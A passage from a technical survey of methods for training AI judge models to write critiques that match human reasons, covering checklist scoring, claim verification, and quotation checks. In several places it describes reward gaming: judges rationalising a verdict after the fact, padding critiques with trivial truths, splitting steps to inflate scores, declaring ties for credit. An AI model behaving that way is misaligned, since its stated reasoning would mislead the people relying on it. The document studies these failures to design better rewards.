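MetaRM needs regular updates because the judge's critiques change during training. A version frozen after its initial preparation started out about as accurate as the updated one but got steadily worse. But the updates use only HelpSteer3, so they can't correct MetaRM's mistakes on kinds of data that HelpSteer3 covers poorly. The researchers warn that HelpSteer3's critiques may not transfer well to people from other regions or cultures, whose preferences may differ.

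A single number also doesn't show what is wrong with a critique. EnGRICH, which Li and colleagues developed later in 2026, instead compares each critique with a checklist of points that a good critique of that pair should cover. It trains two helper models alongside the judge, one to write the checklist and one to make the comparison. It uses 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with labels only.

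To prepare the checklist writer, the team had a larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turn human critiques into checklists. The writer then learned to produce similar checklists from the prompt and responses, without access to the human critique or the label. Each checklist has one to five points, each a specific claim about one response, such as that response B gets a multiplication wrong. The checker marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. It would mark the multiplication point as missing if the critique only calls response B less detailed, and as incorrect if the critique says B's calculation is right.

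With $m$ matched points, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

Suppose the checklist for the "Tips" pair contained the expert's four points. A critique that matched three and didn't mention the hashtags would score 6/7, or 0.86. If it matched the same three but praised the hashtags as a good fit for advertising, it would contradict the checklist and score 6/8, or 0.75.

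Li and colleagues call this score an F1, but its precision term, $m/(m+e)$, is unusual. It divides the number of matched points by the number matched or incorrect, so it covers only what the critique says about points on the checklist. False statements about anything else don't lower the judge's score, and neither does padding.

The checklist writer trains alongside the judge. It writes three or four checklists for each pair, and the checker applies each one to the same eight critiques. The writer is rewarded more for a checklist on which critiques with correct verdicts score higher than critiques with incorrect ones. For pairs with a human critique, it is also rewarded more if its checklist ranks the critiques within each group in the same order as the checklist based on that human critique.

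The label is the only guide for the 48,000 other pairs, which weakens the supervision. A checklist can separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones even if its claims are false, as long as those claims tend to accompany the correct verdict. If a checklist wrongly states that response B made a calculation error, a judge that checked the calculation and correctly reported no error would lose credit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures quality only relative to the checklist and the checker's marks.

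EnGRICH also uses the checklist when all eight verdicts are wrong and the judge would otherwise learn nothing from the pair. It picks one of the failed critiques at random and shows it to the judge with the marked checklist but not the label. The judge then writes a revised critique and verdict. If the new verdict is correct, the revision replaces the original in the group, and the judge trains on the revision as if it had written it from the prompt and responses alone.

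### References written with the label in view

R-Align has a reference critique for every training pair because Gemini 3 Pro writes them all. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merges the annotators' comments. Lai and colleagues instruct it to treat the annotators' findings as true and, when annotators disagree, to put objective errors ahead of matters of taste. The other datasets, which include general, coding and mathematics pairs, have only labels. For these, Gemini receives the prompt, both responses and the label, with instructions to explain why the preferred response is better rather than decide the winner itself.

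A reference produced this way may be a justification after the fact. Some labels are mistakes, and others rest on reasons unavailable to Gemini, but it has to justify them all. If it finds no material difference between the responses, it is instructed to explain how minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting justify the label. Suppose an annotator clicked on the wrong response, and that response contained a bulleted list. Gemini might write that the list makes the answer easier to read, and the judge would then earn a reward for giving the same reason. Lai and colleagues designed R-Align to discourage this kind of critique.

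Their results give a rough idea of how often Gemini has to argue for a response it would not choose. They also used label-based references for two test sets, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference. Without the label, Gemini 3 Pro picked the labelled response for 92.0% of RewardBench 2 pairs but only 62.7% of PPE-Preference pairs, so more than a third of the PPE-Preference references argue for a response that Gemini did not choose on its own.

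Some of those references are probably sound, since knowing which response people preferred can help a model find a fault it would otherwise have missed. Others may be rationalisations, and the two are hard to tell apart by reading. The developer could check by having Gemini also write a critique in favour of the other response. If a reader who doesn't know the label finds both critiques equally convincing, the pair of responses is a poor source of critique supervision, and the developer could use only its label.

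### Effects on the judges' critiques

RationaleRM's results show the effect of the reward most directly, because Wang and colleagues trained otherwise identical judges with and without it. The scores below are the average coverage of the human points. One model graded the critiques in training, and a different model graded the tests.

| Judge | HelpSteer3-Atomic | Creative writing (CW-Atomic) |
|---|---|---|
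| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdict-only reward | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Critique reward | 0.372 | 0.253 |

Training with the verdict-only reward made the critiques agree less with human reasons, whereas the critique reward raised agreement by almost half on HelpSteer3-Atomic. Both judges earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts during training, so someone watching only that reward would not have noticed the difference.

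The improvement barely carried over to creative writing, where other annotators had written the references. Agreement there rose by only 0.014 from its starting point, although it stayed well above the verdict-only judge's. Most of what the judge learned seems specific to the kind of data it trained on.

Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 label flaws in the judge's individual reasons. Before training, 18% of reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other. Verdict-only training raised this share to 62%, and the researchers suggest that the judge often chose a winner first and then praised it. With the critique reward, the share fell to 0.05%, and 98.7% of the reasons cited concrete evidence.

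Part of that fall probably comes from the format of the references. The HelpSteer3 lists contain only faults, so praise is unlikely to match them, and a judge soon learns not to offer any. The same habit might explain the weak result on creative writing, where the references include both strengths and weaknesses. Training on references that contain both would be a simple way to test this.

R-Align reduced spurious correctness for both of the judges that Lai and colleagues trained.

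| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, verdict-only reward | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 34.6% | 21.7% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict-only reward | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |

The improvement is consistent across models and test sets, though more than a quarter of the larger judge's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 still came with critiques that failed the check. These figures may overstate the gain, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references for both training and testing and also graded the tests. The judges could have improved partly by learning the kinds of reasons Gemini tends to give.

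Li and colleagues removed parts of EnGRICH one at a time to see what each contributed. They trained Gemma3-12B as the judge, tested it on HelpSteer3, and had GPT-5.5 apply RM-NLHF's F1 threshold to decide which critiques were flawed. With the full method, 17.1% of correct verdicts had flawed critiques, compared with 25.8% when the reward left out the checklist score. The rate was 22.1% when they kept the score but applied it and the guided revisions only to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. The generated checklists therefore seem to help on pairs that have only labels, even though they provide weaker supervision. In a separate experiment with a smaller judge, critiques improved as the number of human references rose from zero to 12,000.

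Li and colleagues also retrained the smaller judge with the RationaleRM and RM-NLHF rewards, and report that EnGRICH's critiques agreed better with human critiques at a similar length. RationaleRM was at a disadvantage because its reward needs a human reference for every pair, so it could use only a fifth of the training data.

All of these measurements compare critiques with references, so a judge could do better on them by imitating the references without becoming more useful. RM-NLHF also examines the judge's vocabulary. Its judge used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, compared with 1,633 for a verdict-only judge, and it wrote "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and "clear" and "comprehensive" less often. These changes are consistent with more specific criticism, but a judge could also produce them just by learning to sound critical.

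Wang and colleagues also ran an editing experiment, which provides better evidence. They used the RM-NLHF judge to select two answers to each problem and had both judges critique them. They then gave the critiques to Gemini 2.5 Pro and instructed it to write a new answer, making only the changes the critique called for. On the HumanEval+ coding problems, 87.2% of the new answers passed with critiques from the RM-NLHF judge and 82.3% with critiques from the verdict-only judge. On MATH-500, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. The difference on HumanEval+ amounts to only eight of its 164 problems. Still, the scoring did not use reference critiques, and the results suggest that the critiques became somewhat more useful as well as more like human ones.

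Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found larger gains for EnGRICH than for the other methods. Their result is harder to interpret because each judge chose its own pair of answers for the editor, so better choices may explain part of the gain.

### When a valid critique differs from the reference

A judge that gives a true and relevant reason can lose credit because no annotator mentioned it.

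RationaleRM's published examples include such cases. In one, two responses describe the moves of a character in a fighting game. According to the human list, response B gets the name of the setting wrong, formats its lists inconsistently and leaves out a section on unique abilities. Among other things, a verdict-only judge correctly pointed out that B misspells the character's name, but the critique scored 0. Misspelling a name is a fairly small fault, so the low score isn't absurd, but a completely false critique would also score 0.

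The question about Margaret Thatcher and "Geoffrey Hurd" is a clearer case. GPT-5 matched all three points on the human list and added that response A never mentions Douglas Hurd, the real minister with that surname. An annotator had also noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but the remark had been dropped from the list as irrelevant. GPT-5 still got full marks, because RationaleRM's tests measure only coverage. The training reward would have been less generous. The extra reason came second on GPT-5's list, so average precision would be

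$$\frac{1 + 2/3 + 3/4}{3} \approx 0.81,$$

compared with 1 if GPT-5 had left it out. A judge trained on this reward learns to keep such observations to the end of its list or omit them.

Lai and colleagues themselves acknowledge that strict matching could in theory penalise valid reasoning, but they argue that this matters little in practice. They note that strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely fail R-Align's check, and they take this as a sign that good preference data has fairly objective reasons behind it and that strong models converge on those reasons.

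Their results support this only in part. Gemini 3 Pro's low rate is little evidence of convergence, since it wrote the references. The rates for the seven other large proprietary and DeepSeek models they tested range from 11.7% for the thinking version of GPT-5 to 29.5% for the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2. That DeepSeek model agreed with the labels slightly more often than GPT-5 (77.5% versus 76.0%), but its critiques failed two and a half times as often. Its reasons may have been worse, or they may have been valid but different, and the check can't distinguish between the two.

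Passing the check is also weak evidence that models agree on what matters, because a long critique can pass by mentioning the deciding factor as one of many. RationaleRM's test is stricter. It measures how many of the human points a judge can cover with a short list of reasons, and the best of the 19 models in Wang and colleagues' evaluation scored only about 0.4.

These two results are compatible, because a strong model might usually find the main difference between two responses and still miss most of the lesser points that people mention. The low scores are also partly due to the references, since annotators overlook faults and five reasons can't cover a list of six or seven points. But if the reasons behind a preference were as objective as Lai and colleagues suggest, the best models should probably do better than 0.4. Even if models converged on the same reasons, that wouldn't prove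 the reasons are objective, because models with similar training may overlook the same things.

A more direct approach is to ask people whether the critiques that don't match the reference are actually bad. The human check of R-Align didn't test this, because annotators judged whether each critique was consistent with the reference, not whether it was valid. The 49 critiques from the RM-NLHF experiment are more informative, because people labelled each one as correct or incorrect. Comparing decisive arguments gave a different result from the human label on only four, which suggests that valid alternatives are uncommon as long as the grader ignores minor points. With so few examples, however, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%.

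On this evidence, the objection is stronger against RationaleRM, which requires the judge to reproduce a whole list, than against RM-NLHF or R-Align, where only the decisive points count. It also matters more when the references come from one or two people, or when the task is a matter of taste. A developer could reduce the problem by treating an unmatched reason as neutral unless it is false. The grader would then have to check the reason against the responses, because the reference doesn't cover it.

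## Checking each stated claim without a reference critique

A grader that checks a critique's reasons against the responses needs no human critiques and can credit a true reason that no annotator mentioned. Sun and colleagues based a training method, DECERT (Decision-Certificate Supervision), on this idea. It treats a critique as an argument for the verdict and tests whether the argument holds.

In one of their examples, the question is how many hours light takes to travel $7.15 \times 10^{12}$ metres. Response A correctly calculates about 6.62 hours. Response B gets a unit conversion wrong and answers about five minutes. The researchers sampled two critiques from the same model, and both preferred A. One identified the conversion error. The other called B's conclusion "factually correct" and preferred A largely because A used the usual rounded value for the speed of light.

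### Splitting the critique and tracing its support

To tell such critiques apart, a grader can work through five steps:

1. Split the critique into claims, each a single statement that someone could check separately.
2. Record which claims rest on which. "B's answer is wrong" might rest on "B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply".
3. Check each factual claim against the responses, doing the calculation or looking up the fact if necessary.
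4. Check whether each conclusion follows from the claims it rests on.
5. Ask whether the claims that survive are enough to support the verdict.

The first two steps produce a claim graph, a network in which arrows run from each claim to the conclusions that depend on it. The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

Checking a factual claim in a critique means checking both how it describes a response and how it evaluates it. If response B wrongly says a journey takes five minutes, the claim "B says the journey takes five minutes" is accurate, but "B is right that it takes five minutes" is false. DECERT's verifier, the model that does the checking, is therefore instructed to assess both the description and the evaluation, and not to accept something as true just because a response asserts it.

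To check inferences, *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) tests reasoning that people have written out and translated into formal logic. A step passes only if the premises it cites are enough to prove it, so it fails if it needs another premise, even one that is available elsewhere. The whole chain must also reach the intended conclusion, because an argument can be valid at every step and still prove something else. A critique can fail in the same way if it argues carefully that response A is clearer and then chooses B.

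Process reward models also check reasoning piece by piece, but the pieces are steps of a solution. Such a model would mark B's unit conversion as incorrect. A grader of critiques checks what the judge wrote about that step, so it would pass "B's conversion is wrong" and fail "B's conclusion is correct". Wang and colleagues make the same distinction for RationaleRM.

### How DECERT scores soundness and coverage

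DECERT's judges write their critiques in a fixed template. For each criterion, such as correctness or clarity, the judge makes an observation about each response, names a winner or a tie, and explains why. A program can then read most of the claims and links directly from the template.

The verifier gives each claim $j$ two values between 0 and 1. The first, $g_j$, measures how well the evidence supports the claim, and $\ell_j$ measures how well the claim follows from its premises. DECERT multiplies them and then applies a rule that no conclusion can be stronger than its weakest premise:

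$$q_j = \min_{h} \; g_h \ell_h,$$

where $h$ ranges over the claim itself and everything it rests on, directly or indirectly. Suppose "B's answer is correct" gets 0.1, and the judge infers from it, quite reasonably, that only presentation separates the two responses. The inference might get 0.95, but the conclusion still gets 0.1.

Multiplying the values along the whole chain would lower the scores of long arguments more than taking the minimum does. Ten claims at 0.95 each would give the conclusion 0.60, whereas the minimum leaves it at 0.95. Taking the minimum penalizes careful, detailed critiques less, but it ignores how small doubts add up. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) instead treats support between claims as probabilistic, which seems to fit better when many steps are uncertain.

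The soundness score takes the weakest claim under each criterion and combines the criteria according to their weights:

$$S_{\text{snd}} = \prod_k s_k^{\,\omega_k},$$

where $s_k$ is the lowest $q_j$ under criterion $k$ and $\omega_k$ is the criterion's weight. For code and science questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for instruction following, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. If the weakest claim about correctness has a validity of 0.1 and everything else is perfect, soundness is $0.1^{0.40} \approx 0.40$. The same flaw in a claim about clarity gives $0.1^{0.15} \approx 0.71$.

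A criterion that the critique never mentions counts as 1, so a judge could get perfect soundness by writing almost nothing. The coverage score guards against this. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads the prompt, both responses and the criteria, and lists up to six issues that should decide the comparison. It doesn't see the critique, the verdict or the label, so none of these can influence the list. It also rates each issue's importance from 1 to 3 and records which response the issue favours.

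DECERT then pairs issues with claims, using each claim at most once, as RationaleRM does with human points. Coverage is

$$S_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\sum_{(t,j)} \rho_t \, m_{tj} \, q_j}{\sum_t \rho_t},$$

where the sum in the numerator runs over the best set of pairs, $\rho_t$ is the importance of issue $t$, and $m_{tj}$ is 1, 0.5 or 0 for a full, partial or missing match. Suppose the list for the light question contained B's conversion error, with an importance of 3, and B's unnecessary switch to minutes, with an importance of 1. A critique that identified only the conversion error, with a validity of 0.9, would score $3 \times 0.9 / 4 \approx 0.68$. One that mentioned only the minutes would score about 0.23. The lists in HelpSteer3-Atomic have no such importance ratings.

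### Whether the surviving claims support the verdict

The decision-support score measures whether the conclusions that pass these checks justify the verdict. DECERT represents the comparison on each criterion as a number $d_k$ from −1 (B is better) to +1 (A is better). A verified conclusion that A is better sets $d_k$ to 1, and a verified tie sets it to 0. If the critique establishes nothing about a criterion, $d_k$ could be anything from −1 to 1, and the score assumes the value that is worst for the verdict:

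$$B = \min_{d} \; v \sum_k \omega_k d_k, \qquad S_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1 + B}{2},$$

where $v$ is +1 if the judge chose A and −1 if it chose B.

Suppose a judge prefers A on a coding question and establishes only that A is more correct. In the worst case, B is better on everything else, so

$$B = 0.40 - 0.25 - 0.20 - 0.15 = -0.20,$$

and decision support is 0.40. The margin is negative because the unstated criteria could outweigh correctness. If the critique also establishes that A follows the instructions better, the margin becomes $0.65 - 0.35 = 0.30$ and the score rises to 0.65.

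| What a critique choosing A establishes | Margin $B$ | Decision support |
|---|---|---|
| A is more correct | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| A is more correct, B is clearer | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| A is more correct and follows instructions better | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| A is more correct, the other three criteria are tied | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| A is better on all four criteria | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When every criterion is a clear win, loss or tie, the score is the total weight of the criteria that the chosen response wins, plus half the weight of the ties. A judge that chooses A therefore gets the same score whether it admits that B is clearer or doesn't mention clarity, which encourages honesty. Declaring a tie, however, adds half the criterion's weight. The template allows judges to leave out criteria that don't separate the responses, but a judge that does so misses that credit. Judges trained on these scores could learn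 to declare ties routinely.

DECERT counts only conclusions that compare the two responses. Pointing out an error in one is not enough to win a criterion, since the other may contain the same error.

A simpler approach is to ask a model whether the explanation supports the verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) does this for judges that mark a response against a rubric, and counts overly vague explanations as failures. This avoids fixed weights but leaves the model to decide how much each reason matters.

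Neither approach shows that the verdict is right. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators in seven languages and found that judges could write critiques consistent with their own verdicts even when people preferred the other response.

### Combining the scores

DECERT's overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

$$Q = (S_{\text{snd}} \times S_{\text{cov}} \times S_{\text{dec}})^{1/3}.$$

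A critique with scores of 1, 1 and 0 gets an overall score of 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.67. The two critiques of the light question scored as follows.

| Critique | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies B's conversion error | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Calls B's answer correct | 0.232 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.488 |

The second critique's perfect decision support is surprising because its case on correctness includes a false claim, and only verified conclusions are supposed to count. Sun and colleagues explain that the conclusions it states all favour A, so the program may have counted some of them without verifying them. Soundness and coverage still clearly separated the two critiques.

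To test whether all three scores are necessary, the researchers planted flaws in 2,000 critiques and counted a flaw as detected if the score fell by more than 0.05.

| Planted flaw | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

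Each score detects a different flaw well, which is a strong reason to use all three. Omissions are the hardest to detect, and the overall score misses about a third of them.

The researchers also made harmless edits. Adding a true advantage of the losing response lowered the overall score by more than 0.05 in 16.5% of cases, and adding true but irrelevant details did so in 20.5%. One likely reason is that soundness depends on the lowest value among the claims, so every extra claim adds another chance for a verifier mistake to lower it. The instructions encourage judges to mention the strengths of the response they reject, but doing so sometimes lowers their score.

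### Effects on the judges' critiques

Sun and colleagues used these scores to pick better and worse critiques for DPO, and examined what the trained judge wrote. Conclusions that did not follow from the stated reasons fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, but claims of correctness that lacked concrete evidence fell only from 35.0% to 25.1%.

The verifier's instructions probably explain part of this difference. The verifier is told to judge whether a claim is accurate, and "Response A is correct" is accurate whenever A is correct. Such a claim can pass the soundness check without being useful. It should add little to coverage, but coverage depends on the issue list, which is the least reliable part of the method.

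Agreement with human checklists also improved. On HelpSteer3-Atomic, average precision rose from 0.206 to 0.262, although training used no human critiques. Most of the gain came from pairs in which both critiques reached the correct verdict; without them, the score was only 0.221. The improvement is encouraging because the checklists played no part in DECERT's scoring, so the judge can't have improved just by learning what DECERT's own graders reward. The critiques still match human reasons fairly poorly.

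### Reviewing the checks themselves

DECERT relies on a verifier that can make mistakes of its own. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried to reduce such mistakes in mathematics. A model checked each step of a solution, reviewed its own checks, and merged the two into a corrected version. The review looked for four problems:

- an error that the check missed
- a correct step that it marked as wrong
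- a correct label with a faulty explanation
- a final verdict that didn't match the step-by-step analysis

A critique grader checks a judge for the last two problems. An earlier project, *DeepCritic* (2025), also had a model criticise its critique of each solution step.

Rahman and colleagues trained a process reward model on the corrected checks. Its F1 score for finding errors in solutions was 65.8, compared with 63.9 for a model trained on single, unreviewed checks and 67.5 for one trained on majority votes. The comparison favours voting, because the verifier checked each solution 16 times independently and the majority decided on each step, while a review takes only three calls to the model. But adding a review to checks selected by majority vote on the final verdict barely changed the score in one version (66.6 to 66.9) and lowered it in another (65.0 to 63.7). A model that reviews its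 own work may repeat its original mistake, so a developer with computation to spare should probably have the verifier check each claim several times.

Giving the verifier the correct final answer helped less than voting did, with an F1 of 66.4. Rahman and colleagues think the answer anchored the verifier, which passed flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and failed sound steps when it was wrong. A verifier that knows which response is preferred might similarly accept weak claims in that response's favour, though DECERT's verifier never receives the label.

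Having an answer can help with other checks. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced MetaCritique, which splits a critique of a single response into small units of information and has GPT-4 check each one. GPT-4 was right about 88.0% of the units in model-written critiques when it first wrote its own answer to the question, and 81.5% when it did not. An answer is useful for testing a claim such as "the total should be 42", even if it is a poor guide to whether the working is sound. DECERT's verifier gives its ratings without first working out an answer, so asking it to do so might make it more accurate.

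MetaCritique scores precision as the share of units that are true, and this kind of score is easy to inflate. When Rahman and colleagues based 40% of a policy's reward on the share of its steps that were correct, the policy learned to break simple operations into many tiny steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 during training. A judge rewarded for the share of its claims that are true could similarly pad its critiques. Adding eight trivial truths to a critique with one true claim and one false one would raise its precision from 50% to 90%. DECERT's soundness score avoids this because adding true claims can't raise the minimum.

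Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, also split critiques into units, each describing one flaw in a response. GPT-4 sorted the units into seven quality categories, and the team ranked critiques by the severity of any problems found. Because these labels could be wrong, the team had four small models revise the response using each critique, and kept a pair of critiques only if the one ranked higher led to better revisions on average. DECERT has no such outside test of its scores during training.

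### Where claim checking fails

A critique can be split into pieces that are too large or too small. When a piece contains several claims, a verifier may accept all of it because part is true, a recurring error in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026). For example, "A's code is correct and handles empty input" could pass even if the code crashes on empty input. Pieces that are too small lose their context. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) distinguishes claims that have local support in the evidence but are defeated by missing context. For example, a judge might truthfully write that A cites a real study but leave out that the study found the opposite of what A claims.

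The best claim size varies. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that the effect of splitting claims depends on the verifier, and *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether splitting helps. Some sentences also have more than one reasonable reading. According to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), earlier splitting methods either ignored this or assumed that the context would always settle the meaning.

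Still, splitting is probably not the weakest part of the process. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 segments (9%), and correcting them barely changed the scores. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), a model extracted argument graphs from texts, and people rated the graphs 2.96 out of 3 for completeness and 2.92 for faithfulness. Judges' critiques may be harder to split than these texts, but DECERT's template should make splitting them easier.

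Ordinary programs should handle whatever they can check exactly. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, planted structural defects such as loops and broken links in argument graphs. A language model found nearly all of them, but it also objected to 11 of 112 correct graphs. On 6.2% of the correct graphs, its verdict changed when it was asked the same thing three times. A program found every defect without false alarms, in about a millisecond per graph. Programs can also check some of the claims themselves. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) verifies claims with numerical comparisons, rule lookups and solvers where the subject allows it, and a program could have counted the characters in the "Tips" advertisements.

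The issue list is a more serious weakness. On 500 items with human annotations, GPT-4o-mini's issues covered 29% of the human ones, and 32% of its issues matched a human issue, for an F1 of 0.288. The larger GPT-4o reached 0.327. Some of the unmatched issues are surely valid, since annotators miss things too. But an invented issue lowers the coverage of every critique that correctly leaves it out, and a judge gets no coverage credit for finding an issue that isn't on the list. In practice, the list is a reference written by a model. The model can't rationalise a label it hasn't seen, but its list may favour a different response from the one people chose.

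DECERT's fixed weights cause a different problem. B's wrong answer to the light question should settle the comparison, but a critique that established only this error would get 0.40 for decision support. In the issue list, an importance of 3 means that an issue is decisive on its own, but the decision-support formula doesn't use these ratings. It would be sensible to let a verified issue with that rating outweigh the other criteria.

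The PRIMEAPE data suggest that the weights influence DECERT's scores more than they should. Annotators favoured different responses on different criteria in only 10.2% of comparisons. In the rest, any set of positive weights would give the same winner. Ties were also common, at 72% for truthfulness and 38% for naturalness. When a critique doesn't mention a criterion, the responses will often be tied on it, but DECERT treats the omission as a possible win for the other response. The benchmark consists mostly of general questions and uses different criteria, so conflicts between criteria may be more frequent in code.

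Claims of taste are the hardest to check. In the example of the person who froze during a presentation, a verifier can confirm that response A offers sympathy and that B explains the amygdala, but it can't confirm in the same way that sympathy matters more. Even apparently simple qualities depend on who is judging. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators called 2.5% of Hindi pairs tied on naturalness but 95.1% of French pairs, although the prompts were translations of the same 20 instructions. The responses differed too, but a gap this large probably also reflects different standards. A grader can check the observations behind a claim of taste and whether the judge applies its stated preference consistently, but the preference itself has to come from people.

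## Requiring quotations and penalising false statements

A verifier that checks every claim in a critique, as DECERT's does, can misread a response and accept a fault that isn't there. Requiring the judge to quote the words it is discussing makes part of this check more reliable, because an ordinary program can look for the quotation in the response. A grader then only has to decide whether the quoted words support the claim.

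Suppose a user asks for a vegetarian dinner for four that takes less than 30 minutes. Response A is a chickpea curry and response B is a risotto. The judge prefers A and backs each of five claims with a quotation.

| Claim | Quotation | In the response? | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B isn't vegetarian | B: "two cups of chicken stock" | Yes | Yes |
| B takes too long | B: "simmer for 45 minutes" | Yes | Yes |
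| A serves four | A: "divide between four bowls" | Yes | Yes |
| B gives no quantities | B: "season to taste" | Yes | No |
| B's rice is undercooked | B: "while the rice is still hard" | No | Not checked |

B actually says to serve the dish "while the rice is still firm", which is normal for risotto. The program rejects the misquotation, but a grader might have accepted it, because the words would support the claim if B contained them. The grader rejects "season to taste" because it doesn't show that B lacks quantities, and B gives one for the chicken stock. Four of the five quotations pass the program's check, and three also pass the grader's.

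A quotation should earn credit only if it is real and supports the judge's claim. The citation reward in *DR Tulu* (2025), which covers models that write research reports, instead adds the two scores together. It gives a weight of 0.6 to how well the citations support the claims, as graded by a language model, and 0.4 to the share of citations that point to a real entry in the model's collection of sources. A report whose citations are all real but support nothing still gets 0.4. A judge trained on a sum like this could earn easy credit by copying sentences at random.

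The program also needs a rule for quotations that are almost exact. It can safely ignore differences in spacing or the style of quotation marks, but looser matching is risky. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) accepts an inexact quotation if its BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, is at least 0.9. A changed digit or a missing "not" might make the quotation false but leave that score high, and small differences like these often decide a comparison.

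Even an exact quotation can mislead if the judge takes it out of context. Suppose response B reads, "Some people think the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. It is not." A judge could quote "the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" and claim that B repeats a myth. The program would pass the quotation, and so would a grader that saw only the quotation and the claim. The grader therefore needs the whole response, so each check requires processing more text.

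CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted passage of code, but an accurate quotation doesn't guarantee that the comment is true or specific. McAleese and colleagues publish one example in which CriticGPT comments on a short encryption program. They note in the caption that at least one of the comments describes an invented bug, although all the quoted code is real. Another critique quotes the last lines of a program and adds only that "these issues" need fixing, so the quotation supports no particular claim.

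### Judges trained to quote

No published experiment appears to compare the same pairwise judge trained with and without a reward for accurate quotation. However, some judges do quote, and studies of related tasks come closer to this comparison.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) instructed their judge to put direct quotations from each response in one kind of tag and paraphrases in another. The reward was +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one, so it did not penalise invented quotations. They also tried a reward for following the format, but this made no significant difference to performance. Such a reward would normally check that the tags are present, not that the quotations are accurate.

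The closest example of a judge trained on accurate quotations is in *RightDiff*, by a different team (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The judge lists up to six differences between two responses. For each difference, it quotes a short passage from each response, names the prompt requirement affected, and marks the difference as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into rules, compares the responses on each rule and gives a verdict.

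A larger model wrote the demonstrations for this judge. Its instructions limited quotations to 20 words and prohibited paraphrasing, correcting typos or adding ellipses. The team discarded any demonstration if a quotation did not appear word for word in the response or if the verdict did not match the label. They trained the judge to imitate 50,000 of the remaining demonstrations, then trained it on another 5,000 pairs with reinforcement learning.

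During reinforcement learning, a grader matched the judge's claims one to one with a reference list, much as in RationaleRM. It was instructed to give 0 to any claim that misquoted or distorted a response, however well the claim matched the reference. The paper describes a word-for-word check only for the demonstrations, so at this stage the grader seems to have judged the quotations by reading them. A program could have checked the quotations with less computation and fewer mistakes.

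On a test set based on HelpSteer3, 10.8% of correct verdicts lacked the right evidence after the judge had imitated the demonstrations. Further training with a verdict-only reward raised this to 22.5%, while the full reward lowered it to 4.6%. Both judges had learned to quote by imitating the same demonstrations, so quoting did not prevent the critiques from getting worse. The judge also needed a reward for what it said about the quotations. The RightDiff team did not test the reward without the rule against misquotation, so it is unclear how much that rule contributed. Qwen models wrote the references for both training and testing, which may inflate the result.

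A cleaner comparison comes from a judge that looks for unsupported statements in a single response. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, used a dataset in which people had marked every passage of a response that its source document did not support. The judge had to decide whether the response contained any such passage and, if so, mark where. Its reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + F_1 & \text{if the format is valid and the decision is correct} \\ 1 & \text{if only the format is valid} \\ 0 & \text{if the format is invalid,} \end{cases}$$

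where $F_1$ measures the overlap, in characters, between the judge's marks and the human ones. The researchers also trained a version without the reward for overlap.

| Reward | Marked passages (F1) | Decision about the response (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 44.4 | 77.4 |
| Decision and passages | 50.4 | 78.1 |

Rewarding the passages clearly improved the marking, including on a kind of task absent from the training data (from 39.3 to 47.3), but it barely changed the decisions. Imitating the human marks worked even better on question answering, reaching 61.3 against 53.6 for the full reward. This judge marks where a fault is but gives no reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewarding quotation makes reasons more accurate.

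*Veri-R1* (2025), an earlier precedent from fact-checking, describes a model that labels claims as true or false and selects evidence for its label. Training rewards overlap between the model's evidence and the correct evidence, partly to guard against lucky guesses. If the correct set has four passages and the model selects three, two of them correct, the sets share two of five distinct passages, so the overlap is 0.4.

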